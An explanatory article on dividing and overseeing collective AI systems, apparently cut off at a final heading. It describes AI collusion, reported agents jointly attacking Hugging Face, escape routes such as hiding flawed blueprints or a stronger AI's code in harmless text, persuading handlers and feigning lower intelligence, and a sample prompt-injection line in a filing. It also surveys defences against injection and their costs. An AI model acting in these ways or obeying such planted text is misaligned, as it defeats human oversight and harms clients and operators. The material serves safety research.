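# Compartmentalization, oversight and governance in collective AI systems

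## Collective AI systems and the case for dividing them

A collective AI system is a group of AI agents, often with people among them, that can do things no member could do alone. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a message channel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of agents already trade financial assets and recommend actions to military commanders. Some researchers want to make such systems safer by dividing them. Each part would receive only the information and resources its task requires, and people or automated monitors would watch what passes between the parts.

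A subunit is one agent or person, or a small team of them, that counts as a single part of the collective. Subunits exchange information, such as messages, documents and results. They also exchange value, which is anything that lets the receiver do more, such as money, computing power, credits or access rights. A password is both information and value, because it is text that gives the receiver access.

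### A firm of twelve agents and three people

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how four agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent plans and assigns the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth runs code on those figures to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

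A somewhat larger imaginary firm in the same trade shows how the parts work together. It has twelve agents and three people in four teams.

| Team | Members | Work | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Three agents, one person | Collects filings and news; the person telephones companies and visits sites | Documents and notes |
| Extraction | Three agents | Reads revenue, debt and other figures out of the documents | Tables of figures |
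| Analysis | Three agents, one person | Runs code to find trends; the person, an accountant, settles doubtful entries | Forecasts |
| Delivery | Three agents, one person | Writes the report, deals with clients and holds the bank account; the person directs the firm | Reports to clients; money and computing credits to the other teams |

Information moves down the table from team to team. Value mostly starts in delivery and moves up, for instance when sourcing needs a data subscription or analysis needs more processors for a large job. The firm has fifteen subunits if each member counts as one, and four if each team does.

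### Where the idea came from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "collective superintelligence" to mean a system of many smaller intellects whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as Pablo records in *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Existing companies and scientific fields are cognitive systems too, so the fifteen-member firm would fall far short of this standard.

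According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's third chapter, a collective system improves when it gains members or organizes them better. It does best on work that splits into parts members can do at the same time. Finding a single fact on the internet suits it poorly, because ten ordinary searchers would be only a little quicker than one, while a searcher ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time. Members also have to spend effort communicating, which a single fast thinker largely avoids.

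In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured general intelligence as a large set of AI services. Each service performs a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Together they could cover any task without one central agent that pursues its own aims in the world. Drexler saw this division as a safety advantage because developers can test each component separately and limit what it receives and retains. But he thought some combinations of harmless components could still behave badly in unexpected ways, and he expected people to build general-purpose agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it.

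Drexler's components are specialists, whereas Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considered generally intelligent members that are fairly similar to one another and work together much as people do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform.) He argued that even a developer who trains only one AGI will have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. He then compared such a collective with a single AGI capable of the same intellectual work, with mixed results. Members must pass information in some standardized language, which people may find easier to follow than the internal signals of one large system. Differences in members' goals may also make the collective less single-minded. On the other hand, a collective could redesign its own organization, and developers might struggle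 to retrain it because it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. Ngo left the overall comparison open, though in a follow-up he argued that developers could deploy collectives under tighter constraints.

A commenter on the essay doubted that any firm line separates one AI from several, and suggested cutting every cable between two sets of computers to see whether both still work towards goals. The imaginary firm passes this test because its analysis part, cut off from the rest, would go on analysing whatever figures it had. Many real systems will be harder to classify.

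Tomašev and colleagues turned this line of thought into a forecast, the patchwork hypothesis. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, as tasks pass to whichever agent does them best. Part of their argument is economic, since a top model costs too much for most jobs and businesses therefore buy cheaper specialized agents. Common communication protocols let those agents find and use one another's skills. General intelligence could emerge this way without anyone planning it, either slowly or abruptly when someone introduces better software for assigning tasks. People could miss it because standard evaluations test one system at a time.

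The patchwork may include people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human help could make the hypothesis trivial, since agents with a capable person in the loop might easily reach general competence. They therefore focus on how much the people decide. If the agents choose the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire humans only for narrow expert tasks or physical errands, they still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The person in sourcing who telephones companies already has this limited role, but the director does not. The firm would be closer to a patchwork AGI in the weaker sense if the delivery agents took over the director's decisions.

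One premise of the hypothesis, that individual models have limited abilities, has quickly become dated. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed only software tasks shorter than about three hours. A year later, in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cited the use of AI to move a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Stronger individual systems make it less likely that general intelligence will appear first in a group, but the economic reasons for building groups remain. Genewein and colleagues also argue that many AGI agents together might form a superintelligence, a system more capable than large human organizations.

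They are more cautious about where the gains come from. Today's AI collectives often benefit from working in parallel, but their specialization is often superficial, with the same general model given different prompts. Whether near-identical models can achieve more than that together is an open question. Their similarity also matters for division. If the firm's twelve agents are copies of one model, they all have the same abilities, and only boundaries imposed by the designers will stop an analysis agent from doing sourcing's work or spending delivery's money.

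### Two senses of "competitive"

A collective can compete with rivals. The firm keeps its clients only if its reports are about as good, quick and cheap as other firms'. The parts of a collective can also compete with one another, as when two analysis agents each prepare a forecast and the accountant picks one.

Opinions differ on whether competition inside a collective makes it safer. Drexler welcomed it because rival proposals and independent reviewers help expose faults. Ngo worried that it could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both market-like competition and deliberate cooperation among agents, and propose market rules to govern their dealings. Genewein and colleagues add that central direction may suit AI better than people. Human organizations need deep hierarchies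 partly because nobody can talk to everyone, whereas an AI chief executive in some sense could.

Designers can choose how much their agents compete with each other, but they have much less control over competition from outside. A firm that is losing clients to a faster rival has a motive to drop a slow safety check, however it organizes its own agents.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

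Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents are after and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of moving left. Either rule works if both drivers follow it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 failures for models without this training.

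Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which language models manage a common resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each agent gains by catching more, and when one begins to overfish, the others often follow until the stock collapses. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

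Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible do not want. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude at drivers' expense. The margins alone do not show how the algorithms colluded, and this could have happened without any developer intending it.

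Some of these problems will probably lessen as agents become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents will have the same incentives and more ability to act on them. They also set aside failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with the agents' goals.

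### Why divide a collective

The exchanges that make a collective capable also let errors and unwanted plans spread. If an extraction agent reads a debt of 40 million euros as 40 thousand, analysis agents will produce an overly optimistic forecast, delivery agents will write it up, and the client will be told that the company owes almost nothing, even though every agent after the first did its job correctly. Hammond and colleagues caution that errors that are tolerable in isolation can compound in a network of agents.

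Plans can spread in the same way. An analysis agent might notice that the director reads only the first page of each report and tell its teammates, which then put awkward findings on the second page. Genewein and colleagues list "persuasion cascades" among the open problems in steering groups of agents, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities that no member has. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the report, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

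Compartmentalization means dividing a collective so that each subunit can read, send, spend and do only what its task requires. A compartment is a set of subunits that share information freely with one another but not with the rest of the collective. Anything that passes between compartments or to the outside world must go through a monitored point called a gateway. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human institutions have long relied on this kind of structure rather than on the good character of every member.

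In the firm, fifteen members who can all talk to one another form 105 pairs, 21 within teams and 84 between them. If each team becomes a compartment and work moves only down the table, three gateways replace the 84 cross-team links, and a monitor has far less to watch. Compartments also limit leaks even if the monitor does not understand what it sees. Drexler observed that a component cannot transfer information it does not have, whatever code it uses to communicate. If the extraction team never receives the clients' names, it can leak only those it infers from the documents it handles. Drexler accepted that inference blurs such limits, but only up to a point, since no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics alone.

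Division helps much less with the misread debt, because the gateway is designed to let tables through and a wrong figure looks like any other. Stopping the error takes oversight, meaning people or automated monitors who watch what the collective does and have the power to halt or correct it.

Boundaries can also do harm. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) notes that a collective may hold all the information it needs for a task and still fail because that information "never becomes jointly accessible". Suppose a footnote in a filing reveals that a company has changed its accounting year, but the gateway to analysis accepts only tables of figures. An extraction agent reads the footnote but the accountant never sees it, so the forecast compares nine months of revenue with twelve. The worse forecast is a drawback of dividing the firm for safety, as are the time and money spent on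 gateways and monitors.

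## Giving the strongest parts the least contact with the world

The gateways in the imaginary firm treat every team alike. In his follow-up to *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo suggested instead that the more intelligence a group of agents can bring to a task, the less it should be allowed to affect the outside world. He called the idea speculative and meant it as an extra layer of security, in case developers lack more reliable ways to make AI safe.

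The proposal builds on sandboxing, or boxing, which means running an AI in a closed environment with very few channels to the outside. Ngo thought developers might secure a few such environments against a superintelligent system, but doubted they could secure every place they deployed one.

### Matching ability to contact

Ngo's premise is that the tasks that need the most intelligence also need the least contact with the world. An AI could discover a scientific theory or make a major strategic decision inside a sandbox that lets out only brief texts. A personal assistant or website administrator needs frequent access to the internet but gains much less from superhuman ability. An operator could therefore cut the scientific AI off from the internet and make the assistant less intelligent without making either much less useful.

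*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies a similar idea to a single system. It distinguishes an agent's intelligence from its affordances, meaning its ability to act in the world, and from its goal-directedness. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have the intelligence but little of the other two. It would only estimate how probable one statement is given others, with no freedom to choose its output for any other purpose. It would never do exposed work such as running a power plant, whereas Ngo wanted one AI to do both isolated and exposed work and so needed a way to turn its intelligence down.

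He thought this would be hard with a single neural network. Engineers cannot remove part of a network without significant retraining. They could limit its thinking time or memory, but even simple jobs can involve detailed calculations and long-term memory, so the network might get worse at everything. A collective is easier to weaken, because the operator can deploy a few members and restrict their communication with the others. This difference has shrunk since 2020, because developers now sell large and small versions of their models and a customer can pick a small one for an exposed job. Members of a collective still have one advantage over a small model, because they keep what they learned from working with the whole group.

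### A power plant at three levels

Ngo's example is a collective that sets out to solve the world's energy problem.

| Who does the work | Task | Contact with the world |
|---|---|---|
| The full collective | Derives the physics of more efficient power sources | Almost none |
| Separate subsets | Design plants, test prototypes and judge whether construction is feasible | Closer contact with people |
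| Smaller subsets | Oversee the daily running of the plants | Intervene on their own in real time |

To form a subset, the operator copies members that know the relevant field and separates the copies from the rest. Some copies might receive further training. Ngo expected that there would be too little data to give the plant designers specialized training, so they would have to rely on their general intelligence, as human engineers do. But running the plant day to day might be well defined enough to supply good training data.

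The argument depends on the claim that a small subset can manage one plant nearly as well as the full collective, and much more safely. Ngo offered no measurements to support this. The claim seems more plausible for a plant running normally than for one in an unforeseen emergency, when the owners would most want the full collective's help.

Ngo conceded that if many people used such an AI, someone would probably connect a full collective to an insecure task. He proposed keeping the source code confidential and renting out copies on cloud computers. The more of the collective a customer rented, the fewer kinds of task the provider would allow. Someone who rented all of it could only submit batches of problems and receive short answers. Rival developers could enforce the same restrictions by running their systems on the same platform or similar ones.

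A customer could get around the rental rule by renting three members under each of a hundred names and connecting them outside the cloud, so the provider would have to verify its customers' identities and look for rentals that work together. The provider also could not enforce the rule on a model that anyone can download.

### A plan made in advance

Ngo himself pointed out a serious flaw. The full collective could design a power plant with hidden security weaknesses and share the blueprint with all its members. When people later ask a subset for a real design, that subset could recite the blueprint from memory. A smaller subset running the plant could then exploit the weaknesses. The subsets would not have to exchange any suspicious messages, because each copy would already know the plan. A monitor at the gateway would see what looked like an ordinary engineering drawing.

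One remedy is to draw the subsets from an older version of the collective, saved before it had thought about flawed power plants. Ngo considered this very difficult if the collective knew much about people, for instance from read-only access to the internet. It could then predict how people were likely to use it and plan for that. The saved version also has to be recent enough to include the new physics but predate the plan, and the collective might work out both in the same week. To choose the right version, the operator would have to recognize the plan when it first appeared, and one who could do that would have much less need of old versions.

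Ngo was more hopeful about a second remedy, in which the full collective works only on abstract problems and never receives detailed information about human society. Subsets could work with real-world data, but the operator would shut them down immediately afterwards, before they could report back. The full collective would never learn what people had done with its work. Ngo expected this to reduce performance, though plausibly not by much if the copies learn fast and inherit the collective's general skill at solving problems.

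Other researchers have looked at the same idea for single systems. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described "STEM AI", a model that developers train only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, while inspecting its internal workings to check that it is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, explained why ignorance of people could help. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people check the result. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that only looks good, so their approval is better evidence of a good design when the AI knows about transport but little about them. An AI without a good psychological model of people would also find it harder to manipulate them.

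Kumar and Garrabrant did not think such ignorance would be easy to achieve. A transit system is for people, so the task contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. Ignorance would also rule out many existing safety methods, which train an AI on human feedback and so teach it about human judgement.

It is also unclear how much useful work an AI could do under such limits. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that developers could withhold dangerous facts from an AI with little or no loss of performance. One commenter disagreed, writing that an AI can do theoretical mathematics without knowing anything about the world, but needs a lot of physics, chemistry and biology to cure cancer and has to understand society to win an election. Another argued that an AI asked to make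 faster computer chips would need to know in detail how present factories work, and that an unrestricted rival could also buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. In this commenter's view, an AI given no facts peculiar to our world could do only a few narrow parts of the job. The post's author conceded that lost performance might be a big concern.

Ngo's scheme is less restrictive because it lets the subsets learn about the world. But the second remedy conflicts with his premise that a powerful AI in a sandbox would make major strategic decisions. A collective that knows almost nothing about human society cannot make such decisions, so they would fall to the weaker subsets.

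Today's agents pose a more basic obstacle because developers train their underlying language models on vast amounts of human writing. A collective of such agents would have a great deal of information about people before it received its first physics problem. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people, but that would be a different AI from the kind companies now sell.

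### What one member could do alone

People still have to contain the members they deploy, even if the full collective has planned nothing. Ngo expected that, with enough effort, people could do this even if each member were as intelligent as any hundred humans combined, as long as it could not communicate with the rest of the collective beforehand. Operators cannot assume this isolation, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents sent each other messages.

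Commenters on Ngo's essay doubted that isolation would be enough. One imagined an AI more capable than a hundred brilliant scientists, strategists and public speakers united by a single goal, with the job of designing and building a power plant. The commenter gave a 98% chance that the AI would build a rapport with the people it worked with, 90% that it would convince several of them that it was more trustworthy than their bosses, 80% that it would talk its handlers into giving it more power or freedom, and 30% that it would escape by copying itself elsewhere. These are one person's guesses, but persuasion is hard to block because people have to communicate with the AI to use it.

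Another objection is that an AI of roughly human ability might put more thought into the weaknesses of its sandbox than its guards had. This is because an AI is worth running only if it does more intellectual work than the security team that guards it, since otherwise the team could do the job directly. The objection is weaker if the guards can use AI monitors, although they would then have to trust the monitors.

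A third objection applies to withholding facts about society. AI design is an abstract subject too, so the isolated collective could work out how to build a far stronger AI without knowing anything about people, and its members could memorize the program. A deployed member could then hide the program in harmless-looking text, and someone outside might decode it and run it. The commenter who raised this thought a single megabyte of output from a malicious superhuman AI would probably end badly, even if well-meaning people had checked it and found nothing wrong.

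*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that any channel wide enough to make an AI useful also makes it dangerous. An AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless. If an AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and she builds new technology from its instructions without fully understanding them, the AI can act on the world through her. This applies to Ngo's full collective as well as to his plant operators, because the collective's physics is useful only once somebody builds a power source from it.

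Competition would widen the channels further. One commenter warned that if operators can adjust an AI's intelligence, each will be tempted to set it slightly higher than its rivals do. They may get no sign of danger before they set it too high, because an AI that can escape has reason to act cooperative until it does. It may even pretend to be less intelligent so that they turn its intelligence up. Companies already act against Ngo's rule. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* points out that they connect new models to the internet, email and every tool they can, because models with more access earn more money.

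### Soares's dilemma

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares objected to plans that divide AI into separate services. He expected that either the services would lack what is central to intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to pose by itself the whole alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people intend. He addressed this to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. He also expected undivided systems to become powerful first and end the world before people with separated services could save it.

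How much the first possibility matters depends on what the services are for. Soares was thinking of a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI. A few agents that run a power plant don't help achieve such an act, but they are still worth paying for to an owner who needs electricity.

The second possibility describes Ngo's full collective, which he proposed to contain without claiming that it would be aligned. He later put less weight on having many AGIs, telling Filan in 2022, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that a large collection of them would probably not be much safer than one. He reasoned that whether the copies are aligned depends on whether the first AGI is. He advised researchers to solve the problem for a single agent first, without relying on messy interactions between many.

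David Dalrymple (davidad) replied directly to Soares in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which proposed separating three jobs: modelling the world and what people want from it, planning, and acting. He accepted that the planning part would contain enough general intelligence to raise the alignment problem. But people would not have to trust it, because its plans would have to pass a mathematical check.

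AI services would first help people build a formal model of the world, which those people must understand as well as they understand existing science. Other services would help them state formally which outcomes to avoid. A powerful AI would then search for a plan, and a checking program would have to prove that the plan very probably avoids those outcomes in every version of the world that the model allows. Clever AI could speed up the check but could not change its result. If the planner hid a weakness in a power plant, the proof would fail as long as the model covered that part of the plant.

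This requires people to understand a sufficiently detailed model, write down conditions that imply safety, and have a practical method of checking before someone builds a dangerous AI by other means. Davidad found all of this plausible and expected any failure to show up before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. A commenter objected that finding such a plan is essentially the same task as building and aligning an AGI, and that the AI doing the search would also tend to exploit any gap in the theorem. Davidad accepted that he was bypassing the central problem, if that problem was building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He defended the architecture as a compromise for a world with little time.

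In response to the charge of weakness, Drexler wrote in *The Open Agency Model* that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Very capable models could fill every role, with some proposing plans, others criticizing them, and others carrying out tasks with fixed budgets and schedules. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he argued that this structure removes the need to choose between limiting AI's capability and relying on its alignment. That holds only if the critics do not collude with the planners, and Drexler thinks designers can prevent such collusion under certain conditions.

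What happened to davidad's plan gives Soares some support. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a version of it called Safeguarded AI, which planned to pay for specialized AI systems that could use the checking tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped the specialized systems because general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the same skills. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the £18 million set aside for this work went to the checking tools instead. The programme had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through such checks, but Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely.

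Soares's dilemma rules out using division as a substitute for alignment, but a strong, isolated AI can still be useful where people can check its work without trusting it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because a small checking program can verify a proof whoever wrote it. Software that comes with a proof is nearly as good, and ARIA hopes its programme will produce a firewall of this sort, though people must still specify correctly what the software should do. A proof about a power plant covers only a model of the plant, so a weakness could go undetected in whatever the model leaves out. No comparable check exists for advice on strategy or politics, so anyone who acts on such advice from a powerful AI is trusting its goals, however few channels its sandbox has.

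## Limiting what each part can read and send

Members of a collective may tell each other everything even if the collective has little contact with the outside world, so operators can also limit what each member reads and sends internally. Computer security and finance have long had rules for this. Researchers have recently adapted these rules to AI agents and measured how much work the agents still get done under them.

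### Three borrowed rules

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In the imaginary firm, an extraction agent may read filings and write to the table of figures, but it may not open the client list, send email or use the bank account. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a system called Progent enforces such limits on an agent's tools. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of privacy in multi-agent systems, extends the idea to messages, in which an agent should expose sensitive information only if its task requires it.

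The Bell-LaPadula model assigns security levels to both information and those who handle it. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) reduces the model to two rules: no reading above one's level and no writing below it. Suppose the firm classifies published filings as public and a client's takeover plans as secret. A sourcing agent cleared only for public material may not read the plans, and a delivery agent working on the plans may not write in the sourcing agent's notes.

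*History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (2010) explains that without the ban on writing down, someone could read a secret and copy it into a low-ranked file. The ban also blocks ordinary work. Delivery cannot ask sourcing for filings on the takeover target, because the request would hint at the takeover. Either a person would have to approve the request, or sourcing would have to routinely collect filings on the whole industry.

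The Brewer-Nash model of 1989, also called the Chinese wall, deals with conflicts of interest in finance. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) gives the example of a consultant who may start with any client. After seeing one company's confidential information, the consultant can no longer see confidential information from any other company in the same industry, but can still see public information. An analysis agent in the firm could likewise start with Bank A or Bank B, but after reading Bank A's confidential accounts, it could no longer open Bank B's.

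An agent can also lose the right to write to a file because of what it has read, which *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) considers unusual in a security model. For example, an agent that has read the secrets of both Bank A and an oil company may no longer write in the oil company's file, because a colleague who works for Bank B may read that file.

A human firm that wanted both banks as clients would need a second accountant, but a collective can start another copy of the agent, one that has never seen Bank A's accounts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) mentions a rule of this type, in which a program starts one sub-agent per customer and gives it only that customer's data.

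### Enforced rules and instructions

The firm could instruct an agent not to read the client list, or it could deny the agent access to it. Human institutions mostly rely on instructions. A bank tells its advisers not to share information with its traders, for example, but they could do so anyway. *Artificial Organisations* argues that software can do better, because an agent without access to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives.

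*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes the same argument about approvals. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" works only while the model follows it. A separate program that controls access to the files can block a deletion until somebody approves it, even when an attacker has taken over the model.

Muruaga's system applies the Brewer-Nash idea to actions. It records agents' actions during a session and blocks forbidden combinations of them. For example, an agent might have permission to read confidential documents and to send outside email, but once it has read the documents, it may not send the email. When one agent hands work to another, the second receives only the access that both the first agent and its own role allow, so access never grows along the chain.

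To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, attempts to steal data succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. The success rate for attempts to make unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the real task, so rules about types of action cannot catch them.

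These results depend heavily on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of attempted data thefts succeed, up from none. The record also resets each session, so an attack spread over two sessions can get through.

An enforced rule may not cover everything the agent can do. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of a filter that checks outgoing email for sensitive information while the agent sends the same information through its web browser. McCann adds that strict enforcement cannot make a bad policy good. The program that enforces the rule can also have faults. Zhou and colleagues report that in March 2026 a bug in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code made it check only the first command in a chain against its list of forbidden commands.

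Access rules leave another gap, because an agent allowed to read a record may still pass on more of it than the next agent needs. *MNC* (2026) reports that instructions, redaction and access control left a good deal of information in internal messages that a recipient could use to infer private facts. *AgentLeak* points out that auditors who check only the collective's output to users will miss these leaks.

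### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before an agent acts. Its main use with AI so far has been to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a company's filing might contain a line telling any AI to email the firm's client list to an outside address.

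*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything that draws on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

A separate program checks the labels against a policy before a consequential action. One policy allows an action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

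With the malicious filing, the check would work as follows:

1. An agent opens the filing, which carries the label "untrusted".
2. Everything the agent decides afterwards becomes untrusted too, because the filing is now part of the text it works from.
3. The hidden line tricks the agent into asking to email the client list.
4. The program finds that the request is untrusted and that the recipient may not read the list, so it refuses.

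The program does not need to recognize the attack to refuse, but it would also refuse if the agent read an honest filing and then tried to do something useful that requires trust. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that because a language model mixes together everything it reads, a cautious system must for now give the model's output all the labels of its input. Before long every piece of data carries every label, which makes the labels useless.

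One response is to work out which inputs an answer drew on and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) did this in a small test, and still none of the 34 attacks got past a policy like the one in FIDES. The method relies on an estimate, so it loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted data away from the model that makes the decisions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how one model receives only the user's request and writes a program that lays out the steps in advance, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents. The program passes along the second model's answers without showing them to the first. A malicious filing could still distort a summary, but it could not add a step that emails the client list.

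FIDES also seals untrusted data but lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. The planner may open a sealed value if it accepts tighter limits on what it can do next. It may also ask a second model a narrow question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and receive only a yes or no. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

### What the protection costs

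Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, none did, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. But even without attacks, FIDES completed only 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent, averaged over the four types of task. An ordinary agent with the same checks but no sealed values completed 42%.

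The score on banking tasks fell most, from 99% to 53%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures were GPT-4o's own mistakes, such as confusing the names of sealed values. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL with similar results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Progent completed 59 of the tasks but let 24 attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compared CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. With them on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. *CapLite* (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 small models and found that it processed more than three times as much text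 as an unprotected agent.

Zhou and colleagues tested a different design, ELBA, on newer models. The agent writes its actions as a program, and a checker rejects any program that would break a rule. Whenever an agent reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source. In the hardest test, the researchers forced sub-agents to obey the attackers' instructions. ELBA blocked every attack, while up to 42% of attacks succeeded without its policies.

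| Protection | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL (*CapLite*) | Average of 15 small models | 59% | 25% |
| ELBA, under attack (Zhou and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 48% |
| Forbidden combinations, under attack (Muruaga) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 70%, or 76% if a person can approve some actions |

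These tests used different tasks and policies, so their results can't be used to rank the designs. The losses were large in every test, and better models only partly reduce them. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies, the loss averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data, and a stronger model can plan for more possibilities. But a stronger model doesn't help when the policy forbids an action that the task needs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Opus 4.7 with ELBA's policies off, but fewer with them on.

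Newer models are also better at ignoring injected instructions, which weakens the case for these restrictions. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted AgentDojo's 105 standard messaging attacks without any policy. But those attacks are well known. Muruaga cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which the attacks succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. A firm whose agents read thousands of outside documents a day could not ignore such rates.

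Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair, because real agents without these protections often stop to ask a person before doing anything consequential, whereas benchmarks let them carry on. They therefore measured the share of tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini could finish without any human approval. An ordinary agent finished 24%, FIDES 50%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59%.

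PRUDENTIA gives the planner the policies so that the planner can avoid breaking them. It can also prompt a person to approve a piece of data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person approves the email once instead of each job separately. The safety of this exception depends on the person's judgement, because a malicious line in an approved email would also count as trusted.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

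Protecting every agent separately does not protect the collective. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent directed several others, and each agent ran CaMeL. The directing agent correctly treated a database as untrusted and never let it change the plan. But it sent another agent a summary of the database. That agent treated messages from the directing agent as trusted instructions, so it also treated an attacker's text from the database as an instruction.

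Their remedy splits each message into two parts. One holds instructions, and software keeps out anything from a tool or document. The other holds sealed data, which keeps its labels as it moves from agent to agent. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two-part messages. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, the extra restriction lowered scores by a further 3.2 percentage points beyond CaMeL's own reduction, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

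The firm's gateways would have to follow the same principle and not treat a document from sourcing as trustworthy merely because it has reached analysis. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved their result only for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes orders from a single superior. Agents that talk as equals or share a memory lack such a clear boundary for separating instructions from data.

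The remedy does nothing about honest errors either. In some tests an agent could not find data for the period its director wanted and returned figures for a nearby period. The director had fixed its plan in advance and carried on with the wrong figures.

### How much a break-in exposes

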